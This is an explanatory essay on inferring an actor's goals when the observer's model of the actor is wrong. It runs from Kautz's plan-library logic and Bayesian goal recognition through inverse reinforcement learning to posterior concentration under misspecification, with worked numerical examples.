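# Inferring goals with a wrong model of the actor: from plan libraries to reward learning and AI assistants

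## What an observer must assume to infer a goal

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. People do this all day without noticing. For several decades, computer scientists have also written programs that attempt it, first to follow stories and help software users, and more recently for robots, self-driving vehicles and medical support. The actor is the person or machine whose behaviour needs interpreting, and the observer is the person or machine that interprets it.

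Suppose a man leaves his office at noon and walks past a café to a noodle shop at the end of the street. The shop is closed for the day, so he turns round and eats at the café. Two observers who watch him can infer different goals, depending on what they assume he knew. One thinks he didn't know the shop was closed, and concludes that he wanted noodles and settled for the café. The other thinks he did know, and has to find another reason for the walk, perhaps exercise.

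*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example with a simulated diner and a closed noodle shop. If the diner firmly believes the shop is open, the diner's route is most plausible when the diner also values noodles highly. If the diner doesn't believe the shop is open, the route is equally plausible whether the diner loves or hates noodles, so an observer can't infer the diner's preference from it.

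### Bayes' rule for goals

The standard way to write down the observer's reasoning is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "proportional to". The term on the left is the posterior, the probability the observer gives to a goal after seeing the behaviour. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour if the actor had that goal. The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave to the goal beforehand. The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every goal on a list, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to one.

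The inferred goal can depend heavily on the likelihood. Suppose the observer considers two goals, lunch at the noodle shop and a stroll, and at first thinks them equally probable. Suppose also that a man out for a stroll has a 20 per cent chance of taking this route to the shop door. If the man believes the shop is open, the chance that he takes the route when he wants noodles might be 80 per cent, which makes the posterior for noodles 80 per cent. If he knows the shop is shut, that chance might be 5 per cent, which makes the posterior 20 per cent.

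Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, based their account of human goal inference on this rule. Planning leads from a goal to actions, and their observer reasons from the actions back to the goal. In AI, *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) uses the same rule, following Ramírez and Geffner (2010), and breaks the likelihood down by plan. For each plan the actor might follow, the observer multiplies the chance that the plan would produce the observed behaviour by the chance that an actor with this goal would choose the plan, then adds up the results. The chance of choosing a plan depends on its efficiency relative to some standard, such as the best plan available.

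Most of the difficulty lies in computing that last quantity, P(behaviour | goal). To do so, the observer must make assumptions about the actor's options (which plans were open), beliefs (how good those plans looked to the actor) and way of choosing (how reliably the actor picks a good plan). The list of candidate goals is a fourth assumption. A model mismatch is a difference between any of these assumptions and the truth about the actor.

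### The four assumptions

**Options.** An act is evidence of a goal only relative to what else the actor could have done. The options open to the actor are called the choice set. Sometimes the observer knows this set exactly because it supplied the options, as when it asks a person which of two robot movements is better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that in most behaviour the choice set is implicit. They treat switching a robot off as a choice between that and doing nothing, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. When someone demonstrates a task, the convention is to assume that they could have demonstrated any movement. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer may get an implicit set wrong, and *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) therefore distinguishes the set the robot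 assumes from the set the human had. For example, if the café was full at noon, an observer who does not know this will read the man's walk past it as a sign that he dislikes the food.

An observer may also not know every route. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) models an observer who knows only a sample of the paths open to the actor and gives each a weight. To find the posterior for a goal, the observer takes the known paths that begin with the observed moves and works out what share of their total weight belongs to paths that end at that goal. If five equally weighted known paths begin down the street the actor took, and four of them end at the noodle shop, the posterior for the noodle shop is 80 per cent. A sixth path that the observer doesn't know about has no effect on this calculation.

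**Beliefs.** Actors choose based on what they believe about the world. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, found that researchers by default assume the actor and observer share one model of the world, including the costs of actions. The observer can then ask, "If I were doing that, what would I be after?" Baker and colleagues make a version of this assumption in their 2009 models, where the actor sees the whole environment and so has no false beliefs about it. The assumption is harmless in an open room, but much less so where corners block the actor's view. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that walks through two rooms until a Japanese restaurant comes into view, then turns back and eats at the Chinese restaurant near its starting point.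 If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the paper interprets the path as evidence of a strong preference for Japanese food, because the agent could not have seen the closure any earlier. If it was open, the same path doesn't fit a strong preference for either cuisine.

**Way of choosing.** Observers generally assume that the actor is rational, but Masters and Vered note that some researchers mean that the actor always takes the best course, while others mean that the actor weighs the drawbacks of each course but sometimes falls short of the best one. An observer who makes the first assumption has to treat a detour as evidence about the goal, while one who allows for mistakes can discount it. In either case, the observer usually judges efficiency by its own view of which actions are burdensome, so an actor who takes a longer route because they enjoy walking may seem inefficient.

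**Candidate goals.** Baker and colleagues open with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns, and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next thing. Their simplest model allows each actor a single fixed goal, so it can explain her turn only as erratic behavior. If she had in fact finished an errand, an observer using this model would reach a false conclusion about how well she chooses, because the model leaves out the errand. A wrong assumption about the possible goals can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about the actor's rationality, which makes the original error hard to trace.

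Dividing by the total in Bayes' rule also makes the listed goals share all the probability, whether or not the true goal is on the list. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, observed that a Bayesian analysis therefore implicitly makes the same kind of closed-world assumption that his logical theory makes explicitly, namely that whatever the observer has not listed does not exist.

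### Plan recognition, goal recognition and the aware actor

Research on these problems goes by several names. Freedman and Zilberstein (2019), in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, separate them by the question each one answers. Plan recognition identifies what the actor is doing overall, and activity recognition identifies what the actor is doing at this moment. Intent recognition, usually called goal recognition, identifies why the actor is doing it. Many researchers use "plan recognition" and "goal recognition" interchangeably, which does little harm for most purposes, though Masters and Vered prefer to keep the terms distinct. A plan includes its goal, but the same goal can allow several plans, so an observer who knows that the man wants noodles may still not know which way he will walk.

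Freedman and Zilberstein describe any recognition problem by what the observer knows, what the observer has seen, and a list of hypotheses. The observer's knowledge comes in two main forms. A plan library is a stored list of plans and their steps, against which the observer matches the actions. A domain model describes the possible situations and how each action changes them, so the observer can generate plans as needed instead of listing them all in advance. The observer still needs a list of goals, and Freedman and Zilberstein remark that it is hard even to define the case in which no hypothesis on the list is right. The observer can't detect this case from the probabilities assigned to the hypotheses, because they only compare the listed hypotheses with one another.

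In keyhole recognition, the actor is unaware of the observer or indifferent to being watched. In intended recognition, the actor knows about the observer and acts so as to make the goal clear. Kautz credits both terms to Cohen, Perrault and Allen, who argued in *Beyond question answering* (1982) that a person who asks a question-answering program something expects it to respond to the goal behind the question as well as to the words. Masters and Vered add a deceptive kind, in which the actor tries to hide the goal or suggest a false one.

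Whether the actor is trying to communicate a goal changes the likelihood of each action given that goal. An unaware actor who wants noodles takes whatever route is convenient. An actor who also wants a friend across the road to recognise this goal may stop and point, or take a longer route that rules out the café early. An observer who assumes this actor is unaware will find the detour puzzling. The opposite mistake leads the observer to treat accidental features of an unaware actor's route as signals.

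### Reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

A single destination only roughly describes what someone wants. The man may care about noodles, but also about the price, the rain and getting back by one o'clock. To represent such trade-offs, researchers usually replace the goal with a reward function, which assigns each state or outcome a number for how much the actor values it.

The reward function is one part of a Markov decision process. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) lists five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, the reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. Baker and colleagues use golf as an example. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot. The probabilities describe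 where the ball may land, and the reward function subtracts one point for every stroke.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value is the total discounted reward the actor can expect from following it, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value in any state. Reinforcement learning uses experience of actions and their rewards to find a good policy. A goal in the earlier sense is a special case of a reward function. For example, in the mazes that Baker and colleagues use, the actor receives a negative reward for every step until it reaches the goal.

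Ng and Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Calling the behaviour optimal is already an assumption about how the actor chooses. In classical IRL, as Arora and Doshi explain, the observer is also given the states, the actions and the probabilities that link them. This fixes the actor's options and, in effect, the actor's beliefs. Even with these assumptions, the answer is rarely unique. For example, if every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so a reward function of zeros fits any behaviour.

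IRL is attractive because a reward function can apply in more than one setting. A policy for one street may be useless on another, but a description of what the man likes will help an observer predict or assist him on both. However, the observer can apply a mistaken description to a new street just as easily.

### The Boltzmann formula

Few real actors are optimal, and an observer who insists on optimality will find that one slip rules out the true reward function for good. The most common remedy is to assume that better options are more probable without being certain. An actor is Boltzmann-rational if the probability of choosing option c from the choice set C, under the reward function r, is

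P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / [sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in C]

Here exp is the exponential function, and β (beta) is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the actor chooses at random. As β grows, the actor gets closer to always choosing the best option. A formula like this is a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour.

Suppose noodles are worth 2 to the man and the café is worth 1, and both are open. At β = 0.1 he chooses noodles with probability 1.221 / (1.221 + 1.105), or only 52.5 per cent. At β = 5 the probability is 99.3 per cent.

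Suppose an observer who does not know his tastes sees him eat at the café while the noodle shop is shut. Before the meal, the observer considers two reward functions equally probable, the one above and one with the café worth 2 and noodles 1. The café is the only option in his choice set, so the formula gives it a probability of 1 under either reward function, and the correct posterior that he prefers the café is still 50 per cent. If the observer wrongly includes the noodle shop in the choice set, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 52.5 per cent for an assumed β of 0.1 and 99.3 per cent for an assumed β of 5. The wrong choice set leads the observer to infer a preference for which the meal is no evidence, and assuming a more careful chooser, with a higher β, makes the observer more confident of it.

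The value of β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. If the observer multiplies every reward by ten and divides β by ten, all the predictions stay the same. Researchers also disagree somewhat about what β should represent. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for an actor who settles for an average reward within some margin of the best, where a wider margin means a lower β. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which traces the model to Luce in 1959 and Ziebart in 2010, stresses that the model describes an inability to optimize, not learning or exploration. Evans and colleagues object that human departures from the best choice tend to be systematic, while the formula allows only for random ones.

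To extend the formula to sequences of actions, the observer replaces the immediate reward with the long-run value of each action. To extend it to uncertain actors, the observer uses the value that the actor would expect given the actor's own beliefs, so a man who thinks the noodle shop is open gives full value to walking there. The observer doesn't have to fix those beliefs, or β, in advance. Evans and colleagues treat both as unknown and compute a joint posterior over preferences, beliefs and biases, though they still had to specify the range of possible actors and a prior over that range.

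## The complete plan library and what it forces an observer to conclude

In the 1980s Henry Kautz and James Allen developed a theory of plan recognition that uses logic, without probabilities. Their observer has a library of plans, sees some actions, and deduces which plans the actor must be carrying out. Every assumption is written as an axiom, so when the observer reaches a false conclusion, a reader can find the axiom responsible. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013) says that Kautz and Allen's 1986 article has framed the discussion of plan recognition ever since. Kautz's doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition* (1987), gives the theory with proofs and a working program, and his 1991 chapter presents a shorter version.

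### The event hierarchy

Kautz calls the library an event hierarchy and treats both plans and actions as events. The hierarchy records which events are kinds of others, as making spaghetti is a kind of making noodles, and which are steps of others, as boiling noodles is a step in making a pasta dish. An End event is one that is not a step of anything larger, such as preparing a meal. Explanation stops at End events, so recognizing a plan means finding the End events that the observed actions belong to.

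His smallest example has four End events:

| End event | Steps |
|---|---|
| Hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunting | Get a gun; go to the woods |
| Robbing a bank | Get a gun; go to a bank |
| Cashing a check | Go to a bank |

Suppose the observer learns only that someone has got a gun. In the hierarchy, every hunt and every bank robbery includes getting a gun, but there is no rule that getting a gun must be part of a hunt or a robbery. The observer therefore can't infer anything about this person's plan, or even that they have one.

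Kautz considers adding an axiom that anyone who gets a gun and goes to a bank commits a robbery, but he doesn't think it solves the problem. For some plans, no list of steps guarantees that the plan is under way. An observer who has to see every step before identifying a plan also can't predict the next step, and prediction is a main reason for recognizing plans. The axiom would also wrongly identify someone as a robber if they got a gun for a hunting trip and stopped at a bank on the way to cash a check.

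### Closing the library

Kautz solves this by having the observer assume that the hierarchy is complete. Every event except an End event must then be a step of some other event, and the hierarchy must list that connection. Three sets of closure axioms express this assumption, and a program can compute all of them before it receives any observations.

The exhaustiveness axioms make the listed kinds of an event the only kinds. If the hierarchy lists only Alfredo, pesto and marinara sauces, a sauce that is neither Alfredo nor pesto must be marinara. The disjointness axioms rule out any overlap between two kinds of event unless the hierarchy lists something that is both. A pasta dish therefore can't be a meat dish unless the hierarchy includes a dish such as meat ravioli. The component/use axioms make the listed uses of an action its only uses. Kautz's cooking hierarchy lists boiling only as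 a step in making a pasta dish. An observer who sees a cook boil water therefore deduces that the cook is making pasta, even if the cook is making tea.

In the four-plan example, the component/use axiom for guns is:

Every act of getting a gun is a step in a hunt or a bank robbery.

The three sets of axioms turn "hunting includes getting a gun" into "whoever gets a gun is hunting or robbing a bank". Kautz proves that they are equivalent to particular uses of circumscription, John McCarthy's method for assuming that nothing has a property unless it can be shown to have it. In effect, the observer considers every complete account of what might have happened and keeps only those in which each action belongs to a listed End event. Kautz calls these accounts covering models. For the gun there are essentially two, one with a hunt and one with a robbery. The observer discards any account in which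 a person gets a gun but neither hunts nor robs a bank.

A fourth assumption, the minimum cardinality assumption, combines several observations. The observer first supposes that there are no End events. If that contradicts the observations, the observer tries at most one, then at most two, and stops at the first number consistent with them. This applies Occam's razor to plans and, unlike the closure axioms, depends on what the observer has seen.

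### The gun and the bank

Suppose the observer now learns that someone got a gun and went to a bank. The deduction runs as follows:

1. Getting the gun was a step of a hunt or of a bank robbery (component/use axiom for guns).
2. Going to the bank was a step of cashing a check or of a bank robbery (component/use axiom for bank visits).
3. Both actions belong to the same End event (minimum cardinality assumption).
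4. No End event is both a hunt and a robbery, both a hunt and the cashing of a check, or both a robbery and the cashing of a check (disjointness axioms).
5. The End event is therefore a bank robbery.

The thesis includes a run of Kautz's program on this example. The program builds a graph with two alternatives for each observation and tries all four pairings. Only the pairing of robbery with robbery succeeds.

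Other knowledge can block the conclusion. If the observer knows that no robbery took place, one End event can no longer explain the observed actions, so the observer allows two and deduces that the person is hunting and also cashing a check.

### An actor whose plan is not on the list

Suppose the actor bought the gun for target practice, which is not in the library, and later went to the bank to cash a check. The observer receives the same two reports, so it again deduces a robbery. Given the axioms, it must treat the robbery as certain, because the theory has no way to express that a conclusion is only likely.

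All the axioms of the original hierarchy are true in her case. Hunts and bank robberies involve guns, and cashing a check involves going to a bank. The disjointness axioms are also true. But two of the assumptions used in the deduction are false. The component/use axiom for guns is false because her purchase wasn't a step in a hunt or a robbery, and the minimum cardinality assumption is false because she had two separate plans. The exhaustiveness axiom for End events is also false, because target practice is a fifth kind of End event, but the deduction doesn't use that axiom.

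If the observer drops either of the two false assumptions, it can no longer conclude that she is robbing a bank. Without the minimum cardinality assumption, the observer concludes only that she is hunting or robbing a bank, and that she is cashing a check or robbing a bank. The first conclusion is still false, but it does not commit the observer to either plan.

Adding target practice to the library makes the component/use axiom for guns true, because the axiom now allows a hunt, a robbery or target practice. But the observer still deduces a robbery, because a single robbery explains both actions, while the true explanation needs two End events. The observer also deduces a robbery when a hunter cashes a check on the way to the woods, although both of the hunter's plans were in the library from the start. Kautz himself used this example to show what the simpler axiom got wrong, and his theory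 gets it right only if the observer has further information.

The closure axioms alone can also lead to the wrong conclusion. If the observer knows that the woman never hunts, it must conclude from her buying a gun that she plans a robbery, because the library lists no other use for a gun. It can also predict that she will go to a bank next. When she arrives there with her check, the observer appears to have been right. In this version, adding target practice to the library before she buys the gun does prevent the premature conclusion, but the minimum cardinality assumption restores it once she reaches the bank.

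The observer reaches a contradiction only if it learns that she neither hunted nor robbed a bank, since no listed plan then explains the gun. In the thesis, Kautz suggests that the observer could assume the library is complete, and relax some of the closure axioms if no small set of End events explains what it has seen. But one End event explains everything this woman did, so the observer would have no reason to relax any axioms.

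### Evidence that arrives later

Further observations can reopen the question. In a short story from the thesis, Leo needs cash, takes out his shotgun and goes to the bank. Later that day, someone sees him in the woods. The observer infers a robbery from the first part of the story, but going to the woods is not part of a robbery, so the observer must now allow two End events. Leo may have robbed the bank and then gone hiking or hunting, or he may have cashed a check and gone hunting.

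Kautz finds this change of mind unnatural, because a reader keeps thinking the story is about a robbery. He also worries about the amount of computation, since the number of ways to group the observations can grow exponentially. He therefore develops an incremental version of the theory, in which the observer keeps earlier conclusions unless new information contradicts them. The observer then continues to believe that Leo is a robber until the story adds that he waited in line to cash his paycheck and was glad to be out hunting moose. This may describe readers well, but an observer who reasons this way about real people will hold on to a false conclusion after seeing evidence that should have weakened it.

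Fiction may be a poor guide to recognizing plans in real life. In *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, Charniak and Goldman (2013) observe that people jump to conclusions more in stories. They propose that people recognize plans the same way in both settings but make different assumptions about how the facts were selected. The facts in a story are usually relevant, while most of what people notice in life is tangential. If so, the preference for a single End event suits Leo's story better than it suits the woman with the check, since no author chose to present her gun and her bank visit together.

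### Why Kautz assumed completeness

Kautz limits his theory to domains where a designer can list in advance all the ways of achieving a goal, partly because he wants to recognize stereotyped behaviour rather than truly idiosyncratic behaviour. An observer could also invent new plans by chaining actions so that the effects of one supply the preconditions of the next, but there would be infinitely many of them, so he kept assuming a complete list until he had some way to control the search. Earlier programs had used looser rules, by which an action "may" imply any plan that contains it, and these generated enormous numbers of candidates with no principle for choosing among them.

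One of his examples is a program that monitors the commands someone types at a computer. Its library has two End events, renaming a file and modifying one. The user copies the file "foo" to "bar", copies "jack" to "sprat", and deletes "foo". The program groups the first and third commands as a roundabout way of renaming "foo", and suggests a single command that does the same job. This advice is useful, but the same axioms imply that copying "jack" must be a step in renaming or modifying a file. The user may have just wanted a spare copy, a goal missing from the library even though a domain with so few commands seems well suited to a complete one. The mistake does little harm here, perhaps producing an unwanted piece of advice, but the logic is the same as in the bank example.

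Kautz acknowledges several limits of his theory. It assumes that all plans are internally consistent and all acts are purposeful, although real people make planning errors and change their minds midway. He leaves aside erroneous plans, which Martha Pollack was studying at the time. The theory cannot recognize new plans, which he calls a serious limitation, though he suggests that understanding a new plan may be a kind of learning. He also doubts that a designer can always specify the End events, since "stay alive" may be the only one.

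To handle some simple errors, he proposes an End event called Error. Each observable action gets its own version of Error, with that action as the only step, so the observer can explain any action as part of a real plan or as a mistake.

With the Error event in the library, the observer first concludes from the gun purchase that the woman is hunting, robbing a bank or making an error. The last is closest to the truth, although target practice is not an error. Once she goes to the bank, the observer concludes that she is robbing it, because it prefers the explanation with the fewest End events, and a robbery is one End event while making an error and cashing a check are two. In the thesis, Kautz presents this preference as an advantage because it stops the observer from dismissing actions that fit a real plan as errors. It also means that the Error event can't help an actor whose unlisted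 plan happens to share its steps with a listed one.

### Adding probabilities

The theory cannot take into account that bank robberies are rare. A probabilistic observer can do so through the prior, which Kautz regards as a major strength of that approach. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) takes this approach. Its model has a knowledge base of facts about the world and rules for building a Bayesian network from it. A Bayesian network is a graph of statements that records how the probability of each depends on others. The observer then finds the most probable plans.

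Preferring fewer End events is a special case of preferring the more probable explanation. If hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a check are independent and each has a prior of 1 in 100, one robbery is about a hundred times as probable as a hunt combined with a check. If the priors are instead one in a million for robbery, 1 in 100 for hunting and 1 in 10 for cashing a check, the combination has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and an observer who sees the gun and the bank visit gives it a posterior of about 99.9 per cent.

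The observer no longer suspects the woman of robbery but is almost certain that she hunts, which is also false. Hunting receives the probability that target practice should have had, because of the implicit closed-world assumption that Kautz finds in Bayesian methods. If the observer also knows that she doesn't hunt, robbery is the only explanation left for the gun, and its posterior rises to 100 per cent however small its prior was. More evidence of the same kind can concentrate such a posterior without making it more accurate.

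In a program that builds its network as it goes, the closure also depends on which hypotheses it adds. *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (2013) describes such a program for understanding stories. For example, given the sentence "Jack went to the liquor-store", the program considers a plan to shop for liquor and, because this is not too improbable, adds the plan's details to the network. Adding only what seems worth pursuing keeps the network small, but a plan the program never adds can't receive any probability.

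Goldman and colleagues loosen the closure in one respect by letting an actor do something for its own sake, provided that the library marks the action as one that people do in this way. They made this change because they work on assistants for operators of industrial control systems, and noticed that operators with nothing else to do often glance at a reading. If the observer gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to getting a gun for its own sake, then even with hunting ruled out, the posterior is about 99 per cent that the actor got the gun for its own sake and was also cashing a check, and about 1 per cent that the actor is planning a robbery. This catch-all works where the similar Error event failed because the observer weighs probabilities, whereas Kautz's observer counts End events.

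They also let the observer learn from what doesn't happen. In their space station example, an operator opens a panel and starts a generator, which could begin a plan to raise either power or oxygen. If the operator then does other things without starting the oxygen generator, the observer becomes more confident that the goal is power. Similarly, an observer could gradually drop the idea that the woman is planning a robbery if none takes place. However, their actors still choose from a plan library, so the observer may rule out robbery without ever discovering that her goal is target practice.

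### Recognition without a library

Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method does away with the library. The observer has a domain model that includes the cost of each action, and uses a planner, a program that searches for cheap ways to reach a goal. For each goal on a list, the planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The likelihood of the observations is

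P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (cost without them − cost with them)))

As in the Boltzmann formula, a higher β means the actor more reliably chooses efficient plans. Observed actions are good evidence for a goal if the actor would reach it less efficiently without them, and poor evidence if they are a detour.

Suppose that each step in Kautz's example costs 1 and that the four goals have equal prior probabilities. A robber needs both the gun and the bank, so the likelihood for robbery is 1. Going to the bank is a one-step detour for a hunter, and getting the gun is a one-step detour for someone cashing a check, so at β = 1 the likelihood for each is 0.27. Both actions are detours for a hiker, so the likelihood is 0.12. The posterior for robbery is 60 per cent at β = 1 and 91 per cent at β = 3, because an observer who expects more efficient actors considers detours less likely.

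The planner can construct routes that nobody wrote down to any goal on the list, which removes one of the closures in Kautz's theory. But the goal list is still closed, and the woman's real goal is not on it. The observer also assumes that she shares its model of which actions are possible and what they cost, and that she chooses plans that are close to optimal. If someone adds target practice to the list with the same prior as the other goals, the probability of robbery falls only to 52 per cent at β = 1, because each hypothesis still attributes both actions to a single goal. The observer could treat the gun and the bank visit as necessary steps in what she was really doing only if the list included the joint goal of target practice and cashing a check.

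## Why a missing explanation produces confident error, and when the misfit shows

The observers in Kautz's example did not have target practice on their list, so they moved their probability to hunting or robbery, whichever fitted better. Statisticians have a general result about where the probability goes when a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters describes how the data really arose. An observer's model is misspecified if no goal on its list, combined with its assumptions about the actor's options, beliefs and way of choosing, gives the right probabilities for the actor's actions.

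Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior of a wrong model still narrows as data accumulate. It ends up on one or more hypotheses, which depend on the model, the prior and the true distribution of the data. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), Berk gave conditions under which it ends up on a single hypothesis. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to infinite-dimensional models. The posterior gathers around the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

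### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The divergence of a hypothesis H from the truth is

D(truth ‖ H) = sum of P(x) × ln[P(x) / H(x)] over every possible observation x

Here P(x) is the true probability of x, H(x) is the probability the hypothesis assigns to x, and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero only if every probability in the hypothesis is correct, and it is infinite if the hypothesis assigns zero probability to something that can happen.

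This quantity decides the outcome because of how Bayes' rule adds up evidence. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Over many independent observations, the average logarithm of this ratio settles at the difference between the two divergences. After n observations, the typical odds are therefore

odds for H₁ over H₂ ≈ prior odds × exp(n × [D(truth ‖ H₂) − D(truth ‖ H₁)])

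Even a small fixed difference between the divergences makes the odds grow exponentially. The formula compares the two hypotheses only with each other, so the one it favors can still describe the actor poorly.

Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem has four main conditions. The observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the smallest divergence must be finite. The prior must give enough probability to hypotheses close to the nearest one, and the model must not be too complex for the data to distinguish the nearest hypothesis from the rest. For a short list of goals, the last two conditions hold if the nearest goal has a prior above zero and no other goal is equally near. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples of larger models in which a positive prior near the nearest hypothesis is not enough. The first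 condition probably fails most often, since people change their minds and one action leads to the next.

### The left-turn example

Suppose a man leaves his office every working day at noon and turns left or right. An observer considers two goals equally probable. The man would turn left with probability 0.8 if his goal were A, lunch at the noodle shop, and 0.4 if it were B, a walk in the park. In fact he has a third goal, visiting his sister, and turns left with probability 0.7.

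Goal A's divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.028. Goal B's is 0.184, so the posterior will concentrate on goal A. Each left turn doubles the odds for A, because 0.8 is twice 0.4, and each right turn divides them by three, because 0.6 is three times 0.2. After 50 days, with 35 left turns and 15 right turns, the odds are 2³⁵ / 3¹⁵, or about 2,395 to 1, and the observer is 99.96 per cent sure that he wants noodles.

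After 50 days, the data hardly look odd. Goal A predicts 40 left turns with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the observed 35 is only 1.8 standard deviations below that. A man who did want noodles would turn left 35 times or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. The table continues the example at the same rate of left turns.

| Days | Left turns | Odds for A over B | Shortfall from A's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
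| 10 | 7 | 5 to 1 | 0.8 standard deviations |
| 50 | 35 | 2,395 to 1 | 1.8 standard deviations |
| 150 | 105 | 14 billion to 1 | 3.1 standard deviations |
| 500 | 350 | 6 × 10³³ to 1 | 5.6 standard deviations |

The odds grow exponentially with the number of days, while the shortfall grows only with the square root of that number. After 500 days, or about two working years, the misfit is unmistakable, but the observer had become certain long before then.

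An observer doesn't always become certain before the misfit shows. If the man turned left 62 per cent of the time, goal A would fit only slightly better than the other goal. The shortfall would reach three standard deviations after about 45 days, while the odds for A were still below 2 to 1. An observer is most at risk of hidden error when one wrong goal fits fairly well and its rivals fit badly.

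At a rate of about 61.3 per cent, the two goals are equally far from the truth, and the odds between them wander at random. After 1,000 days, the observer still has about an 87 per cent chance of giving one of the goals, which could be either, a posterior above 99 per cent. Berk's 1966 paper includes an example in which the posterior never settles among the tied hypotheses. Exact ties are rare, and Kleijn and van der Vaart call their own example somewhat artificial, but near ties occur in practice. Biologists who infer evolutionary trees from genetic data often compare trees that are almost equally right or wrong. According to *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, Bayesian methods can then assign more and more certainty to an incorrect tree as the data grow.

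An observer with a misspecified model can also misjudge how precisely the data locate the nearest hypothesis. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives the example of estimating an average with a model that assumes the data have a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is 3, an interval that should contain the true average 95 per cent of the time will contain it only about 49 per cent of the time. If the data vary less than the model assumes, the interval is too wide and the observer is underconfident. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves versions of this theorem that rely on convexity instead of the usual smoothness assumptions.

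Some wrong assumptions do no lasting harm. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) show that a Bayesian who fits a curve to data and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still find the right curve, because the hypothesis nearest the truth includes that curve. An observer with a slightly wrong model of an actor's mistakes may likewise infer the right goal. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because hypotheses with very different goals can predict similar behaviour, which makes the divergence between them small.

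### Good predictions from the wrong goal

In a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans argue that accurate predictions of an actor's behavior are weak evidence that an inferred goal is correct. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system that understands the goal can predict all 100, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would bring its score below 99.

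Counting correct predictions ignores how surprising each failure was. Bayes' rule takes this into account, but that isn't always enough to favour the correct hypothesis. Suppose the enjoyment hypothesis assigns boring work a probability of 99.9 per cent every day, including day 100. The correct hypothesis predicts the change on day 100, but gets some details of the person's routine wrong, so it assigns only 95 per cent to what happens each day. After 99 days, the odds are about 145 to 1 in favour of enjoyment. After day 100, they are about 6.5 to 1 in favour of the correct goal. If the correct hypothesis had assigned only 90 per cent to each day's events, enjoyment would still lead by 34 to 1 after day 100.

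An observer who stops watching on day 99 never sees the evidence that would correct the error. Steinhardt and Evans expect this to be common, because most available data consist of short snapshots of many people. Even the long records that internet companies hold mostly cover what people do online, so a student's log may show months of reading course notes but not the exam.

They consider the objection that a correct understanding of the goal would eventually predict better, because it would also predict finer details, such as which topics the student revises. They find this reasonable but not reassuring, because the opposite had happened in language modelling. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet the models that best predicted the next word treated language essentially as a linear sequence.

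If a short cut to the goal appeared, the enjoyment hypothesis would at least fail, since it predicts that the person would carry on with the boring work. In another example, a change in circumstances might not expose the error. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, but Steinhardt and Evans think that he may not value it, and that an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes. They conclude that predicting someone's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning their values.

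The Bob example depends on people being able to persistently choose what they do not value. A reader who defines values by choices would say the observer has made no mistake. The 99-day example doesn't depend on this assumption, because there the observer is wrong about what the person would choose.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulate an observer who becomes confident and then loses that confidence. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last possible day. The observer assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with an unknown amount of noise. Without noise, she would do the task on day 1 or never, since waiting only reduces the reward. After six days of waiting, the observer is very confident that Alice doesn't care about the task. When she completes it, the observer's estimate of how much she cares returns almost to its starting point,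 because the observer now attributes the whole sequence to noise.

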